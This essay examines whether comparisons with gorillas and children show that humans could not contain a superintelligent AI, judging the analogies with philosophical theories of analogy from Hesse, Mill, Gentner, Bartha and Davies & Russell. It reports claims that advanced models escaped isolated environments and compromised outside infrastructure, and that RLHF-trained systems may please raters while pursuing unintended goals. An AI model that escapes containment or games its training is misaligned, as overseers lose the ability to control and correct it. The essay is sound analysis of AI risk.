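# What comparisons with apes and children can show about containing superintelligent AI

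## The arguments from apes and from children

Humans decide what happens to gorillas, and adults rather than small children run households, schools and governments. Researchers and commentators often use one or both of these facts to argue that people could not keep control of an AI far more intelligent than themselves. Both arguments are analogies, which use a familiar relationship (the source) to infer something about a less familiar one (the target). The target here is the relationship between humanity and a superintelligent AI, with humanity in the place of the gorillas or the children.

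"Superintelligent" has no settled technical meaning. A typical definition comes from an October 2025 open letter by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, which called for a ban on developing such systems. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* quotes the letter as describing AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A program that outdid every living mathematician but was worse than a competent manager at running a shop would not meet this demanding standard.

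An ability gap is a difference in general cognitive ability between two parties. There is a wide gap between humans and gorillas, and between adults and three-year-olds. By definition, there would also be a wide gap between a superintelligent AI and humans. The definition covers only general ability, so it excludes cases like the pocket calculator, which is better than any person at long division. Nobody thinks that advantage affects who controls whom.

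### Containment and alignment

Containment means keeping an AI's effects on the world within limits that people set, whatever the AI's aims. Containment measures include cutting a system off from the internet and having a reliable way to switch it off. Alignment means giving the AI the right aims. The best-known alignment technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies current AI, doubts that this is enough. Field (2026), in *‘Sock puppets’*, reports his view that a system can learn to produce answers people like without pursuing the goals they intended.

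Alignment and containment can each exist without the other. A badly aligned AI that cannot get past its limits is contained, and a well-aligned one that gets out has escaped containment even if it does only good. An AI that wanted to stay within its limits would be easy to contain, but the definition doesn't allow us to rely on that, because the limits have to hold whatever the AI wants.

The analogies illustrate loss of control, which is not the same as harm. Some gorillas live safely in reserves because people want them to, but they are no more in charge than the gorillas that poachers shoot. An argument that humans would suffer from losing control therefore needs a further premise about the AI's goals. Popular statements of the argument usually add one without identifying it as a separate premise. For example, Envisioning's *Gorilla Problem*, an online explainer, says humanity would end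 up like the gorillas if a superintelligence emerged with goals at odds with human welfare.

Containment is also a current policy question. On 13 October 2026, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, signed an open letter with about 400 other scientists. They want an international body to record containment failures and set containment standards for AI models that can hack, according to *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026). *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures* (Kervin, 2026) reports that they also want such models kept off the internet by default. Their reason is that several advanced models have already got out of isolated environments and compromised outside infrastructure, according to CNN Chile's summary of the letter in *Más de 410 científicos de una treintena de países exigen un organismo* (2026).

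That argument rests on incidents and does not depend on a comparison with gorillas. But incidents are evidence mainly about the models that caused them and the barriers those models got through. There are no incidents involving systems much more capable than any yet built, so people reason about such systems by comparison with apes and children.

### The two arguments

The ape argument is usually called the "gorilla problem", a name from Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. Gorillas and humans descend from common ancestors, but humans became far more intelligent, and the survival of gorillas now depends on human decisions in which they have no part. If people build machines that surpass them in intelligence as much as they surpass gorillas, they may put themselves in the gorillas' position. Russell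 asks of such machines, "How do we ensure that they never, ever have power over us?" He calls the general difficulty the problem of control and describes it as "retaining absolute power over machines that are more powerful than us", which sounds close to a contradiction.

The argument from children has more than one version. Hinton used it in Toronto in November 2026, a month after signing the letter on containment. He asked how a relatively unintelligent human could supervise a much more intelligent system, likened this to "asking a five-year-old child to supervise an extremely tough adult", and added that the difference in intelligence could be much greater. In a version by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, an eight-year-old must hire an adult to run a company. In both versions, the child starts out formally in charge, as people do with AI, whereas gorillas were never in charge of humans.

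There is some evidence of how often the underlying idea turns up in public debate. Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, studied what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview programme, had said about AI. They had language models break each guest's remarks into chains of reasoning, each with its premises and a conclusion; two models worked separately and a third reconciled their results. In the first version of the study, 463 episodes yielded 1,130 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI. A later version adds a catalogue of the causal stories behind each side's view of the threat to human existence, and one of them has the title "Intelligence gap makes AI uncontrollable". It runs as follows:

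1. AI quickly reaches human-level intelligence and passes it.
2. A vastly more intelligent entity can model, predict and exploit less intelligent beings.
3. Humans therefore cannot control the AI, negotiate with it or contest what it does.
4. The imbalance of power exposes humanity to manipulation, abuse and catastrophe.

The catalogue lists six chains of reasoning from four speakers for this story, and fourteen from twelve speakers for a neighbouring entry in which a superintelligence with the wrong goals displaces humanity. So some guests on this podcast made the argument from the gap alone, but it was not the main reason for pessimism there. These numbers are small, the guests of one podcast don't represent any wider group, and the catalogue doesn't record how many of the four speakers had apes or children in mind. Step 2 of the story is the general rule that both comparisons illustrate,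 without reference to any particular animal or age.

### Three strengths of conclusion

People draw at least three distinct conclusions from these comparisons, and the same person may shift from one to another within a paragraph.

The weakest is that containment *could* fail. Failure is a real possibility that deserves attention, and the claim attaches no probability to it. Russell's use of the gorillas fits here best. The last part of his book proposes a different way of building AI so that machines remain beneficial to humans, which would be a strange thing to write for someone who thought the gorillas had settled the matter. A conclusion of this strength can still justify a good deal of caution. Hinton's own estimate of the risk that AI will kill everyone within the next few decades is 10 to 20 per cent, and Constantin reports his remark that nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent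 chance of crashing. (That figure is for extinction. Containment might fail without anyone dying of it, so his figure for containment failure could well be higher.)

The next claim is that containment would more likely fail than succeed. Hinton leaned toward this view in Toronto when he said that there are "not many examples" in nature of the less intelligent party being in control, though he thereby conceded that there are some. This is a claim about frequency. If weaker parties rarely keep control of stronger ones, then the next weaker party probably won't either, assuming that it resembles the earlier ones in the ways that matter.

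The strongest claim is that containment would almost certainly fail, so relying on it is hardly a plan. Truong and colleagues' models attribute a similar premise, that controlling a superintelligence is fundamentally impossible, to Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has written widely on AI control. The same chain of argument includes a forecast that people who survive might live like animals in a zoo. It would be unfair to treat his confidence as resting on that comparison, because he also holds that no test can rule out deception by the AI, and that an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender must find them all.

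Ordinary wording often leaves it unclear which of the three a speaker means. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke alongside Hinton in Toronto, said that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". When the stakes are this large, "high" could describe a risk of one in five or of four in five.

Standards, tests and a register of failures make sense if containment could fail, since they might lower the odds. But if containment would almost certainly fail, effort spent on improving it is mostly wasted, and the natural response is not to build the system. An argument that shows only that containment could fail does harm when people quote it as evidence that it almost certainly would, even if every sentence in the argument is true.

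### The gap hypothesis

The ape argument is that humans are much more intelligent than gorillas and control what happens to them, so a superintelligent AI, which would be much more intelligent than humans, would control what happens to humans.

The last step doesn't follow from the first three. The first two steps describe a single case in which a large ability gap and a loss of control occur together. The conclusion also requires two assumptions, that the gap caused the loss of control and that a gap would do so again in a case that differs from the first in many ways. The most direct way to supply both is a general claim, the *gap hypothesis*, that a large enough ability gap is by itself enough for the weaker party to lose control.

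If the gap hypothesis is true, greater intelligence is enough for dominance by itself, and there is no need to check whether a superintelligent AI would have other advantages. But humans may have come to dominate gorillas through intelligence together with something else, such as living in large cooperating groups. In that case, a superintelligent AI would need that other advantage or a substitute for it, and the argument is incomplete until someone shows that it would have one. The same applies to the comparison with children, since adults have money and physical strength as well as greater intelligence.

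People rarely state the hypothesis outright. In the first version of their study, Truong and colleagues found that about 96 per cent of the chains left at least one premise unspoken, as were about half of all causal premises. The later version looks for the earliest point of conflict in each of 7,477 pairs of opposed conclusions about the threat to human existence. That point was a causal claim in 40 per cent of pairs, compared with the 29 per cent expected from the share of causal claims among all premises.

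One of the optimists' stories in the catalogue directly contradicts the gap hypothesis. In it, intelligence and autonomy are separable, a highly intelligent system need not be uncontrolled, and the danger comes from losing control, not from intelligence itself. In another, the urge to dominate comes from natural selection, and an AI that people designed would lack it. This second story has little or no bearing on the gap hypothesis. An AI with no wish to get out might never test its limits, but that is little evidence of whether the limits would hold against an AI that wanted to get out.

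The hypothesis can look better supported than it is in two ways. The first involves the definition of intelligence. Russell counts humans and machines as intelligent "to the extent that" we can expect their actions to achieve their objectives. That definition is reasonable for an engineer, but if the ability gap is a gap in intelligence defined this way, the hypothesis is nearly true by definition, because whichever party ends up in control will count as more able for having achieved its objectives. For the hypothesis to be an empirical claim, ability has to be measured independently of who wins. One would measure how well each party reasons, plans and learns, and then see who controls whom.

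The other way relies on the phrase "large enough". If someone cites a case where the weaker party kept control, a defender of the hypothesis can always answer that the gap in that case was too small. For the hypothesis to bear on AI, its defender must specify how large a gap is enough, and that gap can be no larger than the one people expect between themselves and the AI in question.

The gap hypothesis is also a claim about what is enough for losing control, and other things might lead to the same result. Russell gives an example of machines that have influence without being more able than humans. The algorithms that choose what people see on social media are not particularly intelligent, but they affect the whole world because they reach billions of users. This is consistent with the gap hypothesis, but it means that position can produce influence on its own. When one party is both more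 able and better placed, as humans are with gorillas, it therefore takes further work to establish which of the two advantages gave it control.

Neither argument strictly requires the hypothesis at full strength. A weaker version could say that a large gap is *usually* enough, or that it is enough under certain conditions, for instance when the more able party can act freely in the world and has time to prepare. How much the hypothesis can be weakened depends on the conclusion. The conclusion that humans will almost certainly lose control of a superintelligent AI requires a rule with hardly any exceptions, or a rule with conditions and good evidence that AI will meet them. The conclusion that they probably will requires only a rule that holds more often than not in cases like that of AI. The conclusion that they could requires only that a large gap sometimes leads to loss of control, in circumstances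 that might arise with AI.

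## Why counting similarities does not measure an analogy's strength

People compare superintelligent AI and humans to humans and gorillas because they have no independent proof of the gap hypothesis and hope the similarity will support it instead. How much support it gives depends on what makes one analogy stronger than another, and the usual answer is overall similarity. Hume thought that every departure from similarity weakens the evidence in proportion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), almost everyone who has written on the subject since Aristotle has started from the same idea.

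### The two-column table

In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), the philosopher of science Mary Hesse set out analogies as tables, with the source in one column, the target in the other, and matching features side by side. Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, reproduces her simplest example, in which someone wondering whether there might be humans on the moon compares it with Earth. Both are spherical, but only Earth has an atmosphere. The row for humans lists them under Earth and has a question mark under the moon.

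Hesse called the relations across a row *horizontal*. These are the likenesses and differences between the two cases. The relations within a column are *vertical* and usually causal. For example, Earth has an atmosphere and people need air, so people can live here. The rows of the moon table give one likeness and one difference, so counting them produces a tie. But the vertical relation between air and human life tells us that the moon is a bad place to look for people.

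Three further terms come largely from John Maynard Keynes, who wrote on probability as well as economics. The *positive analogy* is the set of known similarities between the source and the target, and the *negative analogy* is the set of known differences. The *neutral analogy* is the set of features of the source that the target is not yet known to have or lack. Here is the ape argument in these terms.

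| | Source: humans and gorillas | Target: superintelligent AI and humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive analogy** | Humans far exceed gorillas in general cognitive ability | The AI would far exceed humans, by definition |
| | Humans use land that gorillas need | AI uses land and energy that people need |
| | Humans are physically weaker than adult gorillas | Software has no physical strength of its own |
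| **Negative analogy** | Gorillas had no part in designing humans | People design and train the AI |
| | Gorillas never planned to confine humans | People can plan limits before the AI exists |
| | Humans never depended on gorillas for food or shelter | The AI would depend, at least at first, on chips and electricity that people supply |
| | Gorillas have no science or law | People have both |
| **Neutral analogy** | Gorillas cannot understand most human plans | Could people understand the AI's plans? |
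| | Humans often pursue their aims at gorillas' expense | Would the AI have aims that conflict with people's? |
| | Humans cooperate in large groups | Would copies of the AI cooperate with one another? |
| | Humans build on what earlier generations learned | Would the AI have an equivalent? |
| **Feature to infer** | Humans control what happens to gorillas | Would the AI control what happens to humans? |

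Humans are the more able party in one column and the less able party in the other. Strictly speaking, the control that the argument is about also belongs to the neutral analogy, because nobody knows whether it would hold in the target.

### Mill's rule

John Stuart Mill gave the best-known rule for weighing such a table. Each likeness makes the conclusion more probable, unless it is known to be irrelevant, and each difference makes it less probable. His rule is to weigh the known likenesses against the known differences, then discount the result for whatever is still unknown about the two cases. If long observation shows that two things share nine out of ten known properties, Mill put the odds at nine to one that they also share any given further property that derives from more basic ones.

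People who follow the rule can reach opposite verdicts on the same argument. In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid pointed out that the other planets, like Earth, orbit the sun and get their light from it, that several have moons, and that several were known to turn on an axis. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable to think" that they had living creatures too. Mill granted that, for some planets, the known likenesses outweighed the known differences, but he gave the argument very little weight because the unknown properties so greatly outnumbered the known ones. In 1933 Susan Stebbing found Reid's argument suggestive and "not unplausible" because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, his conclusion was so modest.

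Both verdicts rest on the standard textbook advice that a weak conclusion needs less support than a strong one and that ignorance weakens an analogy. The textbooks give no rule for how far a weaker conclusion makes up for ignorance, so Mill and Stebbing could agree about every row of Reid's table and still disagree about how strong the analogy was.

The ape argument is open to the same dispute. Like Reid's, it seems stronger when it concludes only that containment could fail. A follower of Mill would answer that we know hardly anything about a system that nobody has built. But optimists often point out that people have kept control of every earlier machine, and this is also an analogy with a superintelligent AI as its target. If ignorance about the target defeats the ape argument, it does much the same to the optimists' argument.

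### Why the tally fails

Even if everyone agreed on a discount for ignorance, the count would still be arbitrary, because properties don't come in natural units. The same facts about apes and AI can give different odds depending on how finely the properties are divided. The table above lists three likenesses and four differences, which by Mill's arithmetic would put the odds at three to four. (Mill would not have applied it here, since he reserved it for things people have observed at length.) A pessimist could replace "general cognitive ability" with six separate abilities: reasoning, planning, memory, learning, use of language and skill in science. That makes eight likenesses to four differences, or odds of two to one in favour of the conclusion. An optimist could instead split "people design and train the AI" into six differences: people choose its training data, its hardware and its working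 hours, and they can copy it, test the copies and inspect its internal workings. With the original three likenesses, that makes nine differences and odds of one to three.

To merge related properties and count them once, one has to know which of them arise from the same causes. This is knowledge of vertical relations, which counting was supposed to replace. The six abilities, for example, might all come from one underlying capacity, in which case they should count once, but the count itself cannot show whether they do. Keynes thought that inference from likeness needed something like this grouping to justify it. He supposed that the properties of things fall into a limited number of groups, each with a common origin, and he admitted that he had no conclusive argument for this.

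The choice of rows can also be biased, because the person who draws up the table usually has a view about the answer. Gentner and Smith (2012), in *Analogical Reasoning*, describe an online argument from 2002, after an American judge ordered Microsoft to include a rival's version of the Java software with Windows. One writer asked whether every six-pack of Coke should have to include a can of Pepsi. Another replied that if Ford had a monopoly on cars, nobody would let it sell them with only Ford radios and tyres. Both comparisons fit the case well, but the first left out market power, which was the point in dispute. Adding more similarities between Windows and soft drinks would not have made up for that omission.

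Some likenesses also have no bearing on the conclusion, however many of them there are. The philosopher Peter Achinstein showed this with swans and line segments. Take the relation "is the same colour as" among swans and the relation "is congruent with" (has the same length as) among line segments. They behave alike in three ways:

- Every swan is the same colour as itself, and every segment is congruent with itself.
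- If one swan is the same colour as another, the second is the same colour as the first, and likewise for congruent segments.
- If one swan matches a second in colour and the second matches a third, the first matches the third, and again the same goes for congruence.

Having the same colour and being congruent are both reflexive, symmetric and transitive relations. If every likeness added some support to an analogy, these three would support the absurd inference that congruent line segments gather in groups because swans of the same colour often do. Mill's own rule avoids this result because it excludes likenesses that people know to be irrelevant. But somebody then has to judge relevance before counting, and Mill's arithmetic does not help with that judgement.

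Even Mill, the main advocate of weighing likeness against difference, dropped the method when he knew something about the causes. In discussing whether the moon had life, he listed its likenesses to Earth, including its solidity, its roughly spherical shape and the light it gets from the sun. He thought these might roughly balance the differences if one considered them simply as differences. But the moon seemed to have no air or water, which life on Earth needs. Any life there would therefore have to come from quite different causes, ones connected with the ways in which the moon is unlike Earth. Every further resemblance to Earth then became a reason to doubt that the moon had life.

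### Matching structure

In 1983 the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed *structure-mapping*, which replaces the count of features with a measure of how well two structures fit together. It separates the attributes of single objects, such as being yellow, from relations between objects, such as one attracting the other or being heavier than it. In a good mapping, each object in the source corresponds to at most one in the target, and when two relations correspond, so do the objects they connect.

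Many mappings can satisfy those conditions. According to the *systematicity principle*, people prefer mappings that match whole systems of relations, tied together by higher-order relations such as "causes" or "implies", over unconnected matches. Gentner and Jeziorski (1993) illustrate this with the comparison between the solar system and the atom. The sun attracts a planet and is more massive than it, and together these facts cause the planet to revolve around the sun. This whole system carries over to the atom, with the nucleus in place of the sun and an electron in place of the planet. The sun is also yellow, and hotter than the planet, but these facts drop out of the comparison because they play no part in the causal system.

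The theory also describes how people draw new conclusions from an analogy. If part of a connected system is present in the source and missing from the target, people fill it in as a *candidate inference*. Gentner and Smith compare carbon dioxide in the atmosphere to water in a bathtub. Water in the tub rises as long as more flows in than drains out, so one infers that carbon dioxide will keep rising as long as emissions exceed removal. People don't draw inferences about the atmosphere from bubble bath in the tub, because bubble bath is not part of the system of flows.

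As an account of how people think, this has good experimental support. It is also an improvement on counting, since it explains why the six abilities should not automatically count as six reasons. The trouble comes when someone treats a good structural match as a measure of how likely the conclusion is. The ape argument can be written like this, with the relation first and the parties in brackets:

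- Source: CAUSE [more able (humans, gorillas), controls (humans, gorillas)]
- Target: CAUSE [more able (AI, humans), controls (AI, humans)]

The parties correspond one to one and a causal relation connects the facts in each line, so the match could hardly be better. But all we know about the target is that the AI would be more able. The rest of its line is a candidate inference. Even in the source, the word CAUSE is there because the person who wrote the line put it there. Humans are also heavier than cats and control them. If we write CAUSE in front of those two facts and note that cows are heavier than humans, the same procedure leads to the conclusion that cows control humans. This argument has an identical structure but is plainly worse, because people's weight is not the reason they control cats.

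*Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) treats evaluation as a separate stage and does not claim that a neat fit guarantees truth. In this stage, people check, among other things, that an inference does not contradict what they already know about the target. For the bathtub analogy, that means looking at data on the atmosphere. Gentner and Smith point out that nobody can immediately check an inference about a future event in this way. The behaviour of a superintelligent AI is such an event, so people can keep using an elegant analogy about AI for years without finding a fact that would refute it.

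A closer structural match can even go with a weaker inference. In 1993 Christopher McKay noted that microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes and suggested, by analogy, that simple life might exist on Mars. Antarctica is a closer match for Mars today, which is extremely cold, than for Mars 3.5 billion years ago, which was warmer. But the shared cold doesn't support the conclusion, because the Antarctic microbes survive despite it. They are therefore better evidence for life on the warmer Mars of the past.

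The table for the ape argument contains a similarity of the same kind. Humans are weaker than gorillas, and software has no physical strength at all. If engineers gave the AI many powerful robots, it would resemble humans less, because humans took control despite being physically weaker. Anyone who judged the danger by closeness of resemblance would have to conclude that the robots had reduced it, even though the AI would surely be harder to contain.

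Hesse noticed much earlier that a shared pattern can give an argument little support. Nappo (2021) reports her discussion of the argument that a father stands to his son as the state stands to its citizens. A father and a state have hardly anything in common except their supposed places in that relation, in which one protects and the other obeys. The argument assumes this likeness, so the likeness gives it no independent support. "Stronger stands to weaker as stronger stands to weaker" has the same weakness, though the ambiguity of "stronger" makes it harder to see. If "stronger" means "more intelligent", it is true of both pairs but does not establish control. If it means "in control", the comparison assumes what it was supposed to show.

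### Hesse's conditions

Hesse's own answer was to count only analogies that meet three conditions. One was that the two cases share some observable likeness. Few philosophers now accept this condition in its strict form, because analogies in mathematics and theoretical physics often have no such likeness. The other two are more widely accepted.

The *causal condition* requires that the relations within the source be causal, and that there be no compelling reason to deny that causes of the same kind could operate in the target. The swan example fails because no causal relation connects the logical behaviour of "is the same colour as" with the habits of flocks. The example of the cats and cows also fails the condition. Hardly anyone doubts that ability played some part in human control of gorillas, so the ape argument satisfies the condition if an AI's ability could work in a similar way. Counting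 similarities cannot show how large that part was or what else was needed, which are questions for evolutionary biology.

Critics reply that the causal condition excludes good arguments. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including colour, a crooked path, noise and the power to melt metals. Pointed metal rods also attracted the fluid, and Franklin thought they would probably attract lightning too. He knew of no causal connection between the twelve properties and this attraction, only that they occurred together in the fluid. His reasoning was still respectable, and his conclusion was correct.

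The ape argument can do without a known cause less easily than Franklin's could. Keynes held that additional cases are valuable for the ways in which they differ, since each difference helps to eliminate a shared feature that might have been responsible. Pietsch's *A causal approach to analogy* explains that, in the extreme, a further case that matches an earlier one in every relevant respect confirms nothing. Humans have power over gorillas, chimpanzees, orangutans, elephants and whales. These animals differ a great deal, but the stronger party is human every time, so the correlation, though it looks strong, can't separate intelligence from everything else that is peculiar to humans. Franklin could also test his analogy by experiment, which is harder to do with superintelligent AI. His list ends with the words "Let the experiment be made", and a failed experiment with a lightning rod would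 not have put humanity at risk.

Under Hesse's *no-essential-difference condition*, an analogy fails if the essential properties or causal relations of the source turn out to be missing from the target. Hesse did not define "essential", but she seems to have meant properties with a close causal connection to the known similarities. Her example was heat, which physicists once modelled on the flow of a fluid. Conservation was central to the theory of fluids, so Hesse held that the analogy became unacceptable when physicists found that heat is not conserved.

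An analogy can hold despite a seemingly essential difference between the things compared. Among all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. One might guess by analogy that, among all boxes with the same surface area, the cube has the largest volume. This is true, even though rectangles have two dimensions and boxes have three. The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that a difference is essential only relative to a particular inference, when that inference depends on the missing feature.

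The same holds for the differences between gorillas and people. The fact that gorillas had no part in designing humans may be fundamental, but only if such a part would have helped them keep control of humans. Their lack of science and law matters to the extent that these could have protected them. The same test applies to similarities. The fact that humans and AI both use land others need helps explain why a dominant party might do harm, but much less why it would be dominant.

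Hesse's account is still right that the relations within each case (the columns) matter more than the similarities between the cases (the rows). Pietsch similarly argues that a prediction by analogy holds if the two cases differ only in ways that are causally irrelevant to it. Bartha recounts that Hesse became more pessimistic about a general logic of analogy, and the philosopher John Norton denies that one exists. Neither view makes the relations within each case less important. An analogy supports its conclusion to the extent that something in the source accounts for the feature in question, or is at least reliably connected with it, and could do the same in the target. The ape argument therefore needs no other similarity if the ability gap is what put gorillas under human control and would work the same way between AI and humans. Otherwise, finding more similarities between humans and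 AI would not strengthen the argument.

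## Three tests of whether an analogy supports its conclusion

Standards differ for judging whether a relationship in an analogy's source also holds in its target. The philosopher Paul Bartha proposed a fairly lenient one, which an argument can meet while much is still unknown. Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who later named the gorilla problem, proposed a much stricter one with a coauthor. The philosopher of science John Norton thinks that general standards are a mistake, and that each good analogy rests on a particular fact about the two cases.

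### Bartha's articulation model

Bartha (2009), in *By Parallel Reasoning*, held that a good analogical argument has to state a clear relationship that could hold more generally. His *articulation model* has two conditions:

- **Prior association.** The person making the argument states a definite link, within the source, between the features that the two cases share and the feature to infer.
- **Potential for generalization.** There is no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of link could hold in the target.

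Bartha accepts more kinds of link than Hesse did, including mathematical proofs and strong statistical correlations. Accepting correlations allows Franklin's argument about lightning rods to qualify.

The stated link also shows which differences matter. Bartha calls a feature of the source critical if it plays an essential part in that link. An argument passes if at least one critical feature has a known counterpart in the target and no critical feature is known to lack one. A critical feature that the target is known to lack is a *critical disanalogy*, and it makes the argument fail. Other differences, however striking, don't count against the argument, and neither does ignorance about whether a counterpart exists.

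Bartha (2020), in *Norton’s material theory of analogy*, applies this to the square and the cube, but compares boxes whose edges have the same total length, not the same surface area. The conjecture is that the cube again has the largest volume. To meet the first condition, one proves that the square has the largest area of all rectangles with the same perimeter:

1. Call the sides x and y. The perimeter is fixed, so x + y = c for some constant c.
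2. The area is xy, which equals x(c − x).
3. The area is largest where its derivative, c − 2x, is zero. So x = c/2.
4. Then y = c/2 as well, and the rectangle is a square.

The critical features are the things this proof uses: the formulas for perimeter and area, the fixed perimeter, and the calculus test for a maximum. Each has a counterpart for boxes. The edges give x + y + z = c, the volume is xyz, and there is a similar test for functions of two variables. The conjecture therefore passes before anyone has proved it. (It is also easy to prove. The volume is xy(c − x − y), and for a box with positive sides both derivatives are zero only when x = y = c/3, which makes z = c/3 too.)

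An argument that passes has *prima facie plausibility*, which means that its conclusion has enough initial support to deserve investigation, not that it has any particular probability. Bartha's justification is roughly as follows. Suppose you forgot everything about the source that you don't also know about the target, including how things turned out. You would then be in the same position with respect to both cases. Dismissing the outcome in the source would have been a mistake, because it happened, so dismissing it in the target would also be a mistake.

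This reasoning is quite persuasive when applied to the apes. Suppose an observer in the distant past knew only that one line of apes would become far more intelligent than the rest. The observer would have been wrong to rule out that line gaining control of the others. People know little more than that about a superintelligent AI, so they should not rule out its gaining control of them. But the reasoning shows only that containment could fail, and it would work equally well if such failures were rare.

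Whether the ape argument passes depends on how its advocate states the link. Here are three candidates.

- *Humans control gorillas because they are more intelligent.* The only critical feature is the ability gap, which the target has by definition. The argument passes.
- *Humans control gorillas because greater intelligence let them cooperate in large groups and build on what earlier generations had learned.* Nobody knows whether an AI would have equivalents of these. The argument still passes, since ignorance is not a critical disanalogy, but anyone who wants a stronger conclusion has to find out.
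- *Humans control gorillas because they are more intelligent and gorillas had no hold over them.* People design the AI and supply its electricity, so they do have a hold over it, at least at first. This is a critical disanalogy, and the argument fails.

A critic who thinks it matters that people build the AI could therefore argue that humans took over partly because gorillas had no say in what humans were like. A less demanding option is to appeal to a counteracting cause. Norton's *The Material Theory of Induction* explains that Bartha's treatment of predictions from causes also covers such causes. The critic could accept that ability alone put humans in control of gorillas, but would then have to argue that design by people is an extra cause in the AI case, and one strong enough to prevent the same result.

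The child argument is harder to set up because its best-known versions are imaginary. No five-year-old has supervised a tough adult in Hinton's sense, so the link between the child's limits and her failure has to come from general knowledge of children. She would fail because she can't tell good work from bad, believes lies, and can't make anyone obey her. If she fails mainly because she can't judge the work, the argument passes as long as people might be unable to judge a superintelligent AI's work. If she fails mainly because the adult could push her aside, the case for a counterpart in AI is weaker, because software has no physical strength of its own. Hinton's word "tough" brings in strength as well as intelligence, and the argument would be clearer without it.

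*Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* objects that criteria of this sort still rely on ambiguous terms such as "critical" and "relevant". Norton similarly complains that intuition takes over at the crucial moments. Bartha replies that he never meant the model to be a logic. He pictures an enthusiastic advocate presenting an analogy to a polite but moderately sceptical critic, with the model helping them find where they disagree. That seems a fair defence, but it means that two people can apply the model correctly to the ape argument and reach opposite verdicts if they disagree about how humans came to dominate.

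### Determination rules

In *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy* (1987), Todd Davies and Russell, then a student at Stanford, tried to work out when a computer program could safely draw a conclusion from a single earlier case. They looked for background knowledge that was strong enough to make the conclusion follow, but weak enough that the program still needed the earlier case.

The gap hypothesis meets only the first of these requirements. Anyone who already knows that the weaker party loses control when the ability gap is large enough can apply this directly to AI, without the gorilla comparison. For anyone who doubts it, the comparison is at most one piece of evidence in its favour.

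Davies and Russell's solution was the *determination rule*, which states that certain factors fix the value of some other feature without stating what that value is. In symbols:

Q = F(P1, ..., Pm)

Q is the feature to infer, P1 to Pm are the factors, and F is the function that takes the values of the factors to the value of Q. It is possible to know that such a function exists without knowing what it is. Now suppose that the source S and the target T agree on every factor. Then:

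Q(T) = F(P1(T), ..., Pm(T)) = F(P1(S), ..., Pm(S)) = Q(S)

The first and last steps apply the rule, and the middle step holds because the factors have the same values in both cases. The inference is deductively valid, so the conclusion must be true if the rule is true and the factors match.

Their example is a used car, which Davies (1988) describes most fully in *Determination, Uniformity, and Relevance*. Bob and Sue each own a 1982 Ford Mustang GLX V6 hatchback in good condition. A dealer offers Sue $3,500 for hers. Bob doesn't know how to calculate a car's value, but he knows that make, model, design, engine, condition and year determine it. His car matches Sue's on all six, so he can expect about $3,500 too. He needs both the rule and Sue's offer, because the rule alone doesn't give a price and the offer alone gives no reason to think his car is worth the same. If Sue's car is red, Bob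 can't infer that his is red too, even though the cars are just as similar as before, because the six factors don't determine colour.

Listing too many factors is safer than listing too few, because an irrelevant factor only makes matches harder to find, while a missing one can lead to a false conclusion. For example, if mileage affects value but the rule omits it, Bob will overestimate what his car is worth if he has driven it 100,000 miles more than Sue has driven hers.

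A rule like this also explains why one case is sometimes enough. Russell (1986), in *Preliminary Steps Toward the Automation of Induction*, describes a traveller who meets her first Italian, who speaks Italian and is called Giuseppe. She concludes that all Italians speak Italian, but not that they are all called Giuseppe, even though she has one instance of each generalization and no counterexamples. She knows from other countries that most people in a country share a language but not a name. Russell held that background knowledge of this kind adds support only if it has instances outside the group in question. By that standard, we could learn a lot about AI from human control of gorillas, but only with evidence about other pairs, including some that don't consist of humans and another animal.

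### The rule that the ape argument would need

To make the ape argument deductive, one would need a determination rule for control. Both sides of the debate mention factors that might belong in it, and together they give something like this:

Who keeps control = F(ability gap, starting resources, numbers, accumulated knowledge, conflict of aims, who built whom)

The factors have to describe the two parties before either has gained control. Humans now vastly outnumber gorillas, for example, but this is partly a result of human dominance and so can't be used to explain it.

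| Factor | Humans and gorillas | Superintelligent AI and humans | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability gap | Large, in humans' favour | Large, in the AI's favour, but of unknown size | In direction |
| Starting resources | Humans did not depend on anything gorillas supplied | The AI runs on chips and electricity that people supply | No |
| Numbers | Hard to say for the period when humans were gaining control | Anything from one system to a huge number of copies | Unknown |
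| Accumulated knowledge | The weaker party had very little | The weaker party has a great deal, which the AI could use too | No |
| Conflict of aims | Frequent, especially over land | Depends on what the AI aims at | Unknown |
| Who built whom | Neither built the other | The weaker party built the abler one | No |

The two cases differ on three of the six factors and may differ on others, so nobody can reason from gorillas to AI as Bob reasons from Sue's car to his own. Containment could still fail, because a function can give the same result for different inputs, just as two cars of different ages can sell for the same price. The gorilla case and this rule together aren't enough to establish whether containment would work.

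An advocate could respond by removing factors from the rule. Perhaps starting resources and who built whom stop mattering once the gap is large enough. If only the gap matters, the abler party gains control either in every pair with a large gap or in none. Russell gives a similar example about driving. Drivers in Japan all keep to the same side of the road, so a visitor who sees one car knows which side it is. Likewise, the gorillas alone would settle the question about AI. But a single pair in which the weaker party kept control across an equally large gap would refute the rule.

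Differences can also be harmless if we know the direction of their effect. Suppose Bob's Mustang dates from 1980 and older cars of the same kind are never worth more. He can still infer that he will get at most $3,500. The ape argument would work similarly if every difference made things easier for the AI. A wider gap would presumably help the AI, as would having many copies. But people's control of its electricity, their accumulated knowledge and their role in building it all seem to help people. Working out which side these differences favour overall requires knowing a good deal about how the factors trade off. Someone who knew that much of F would have little need for the comparison with gorillas.

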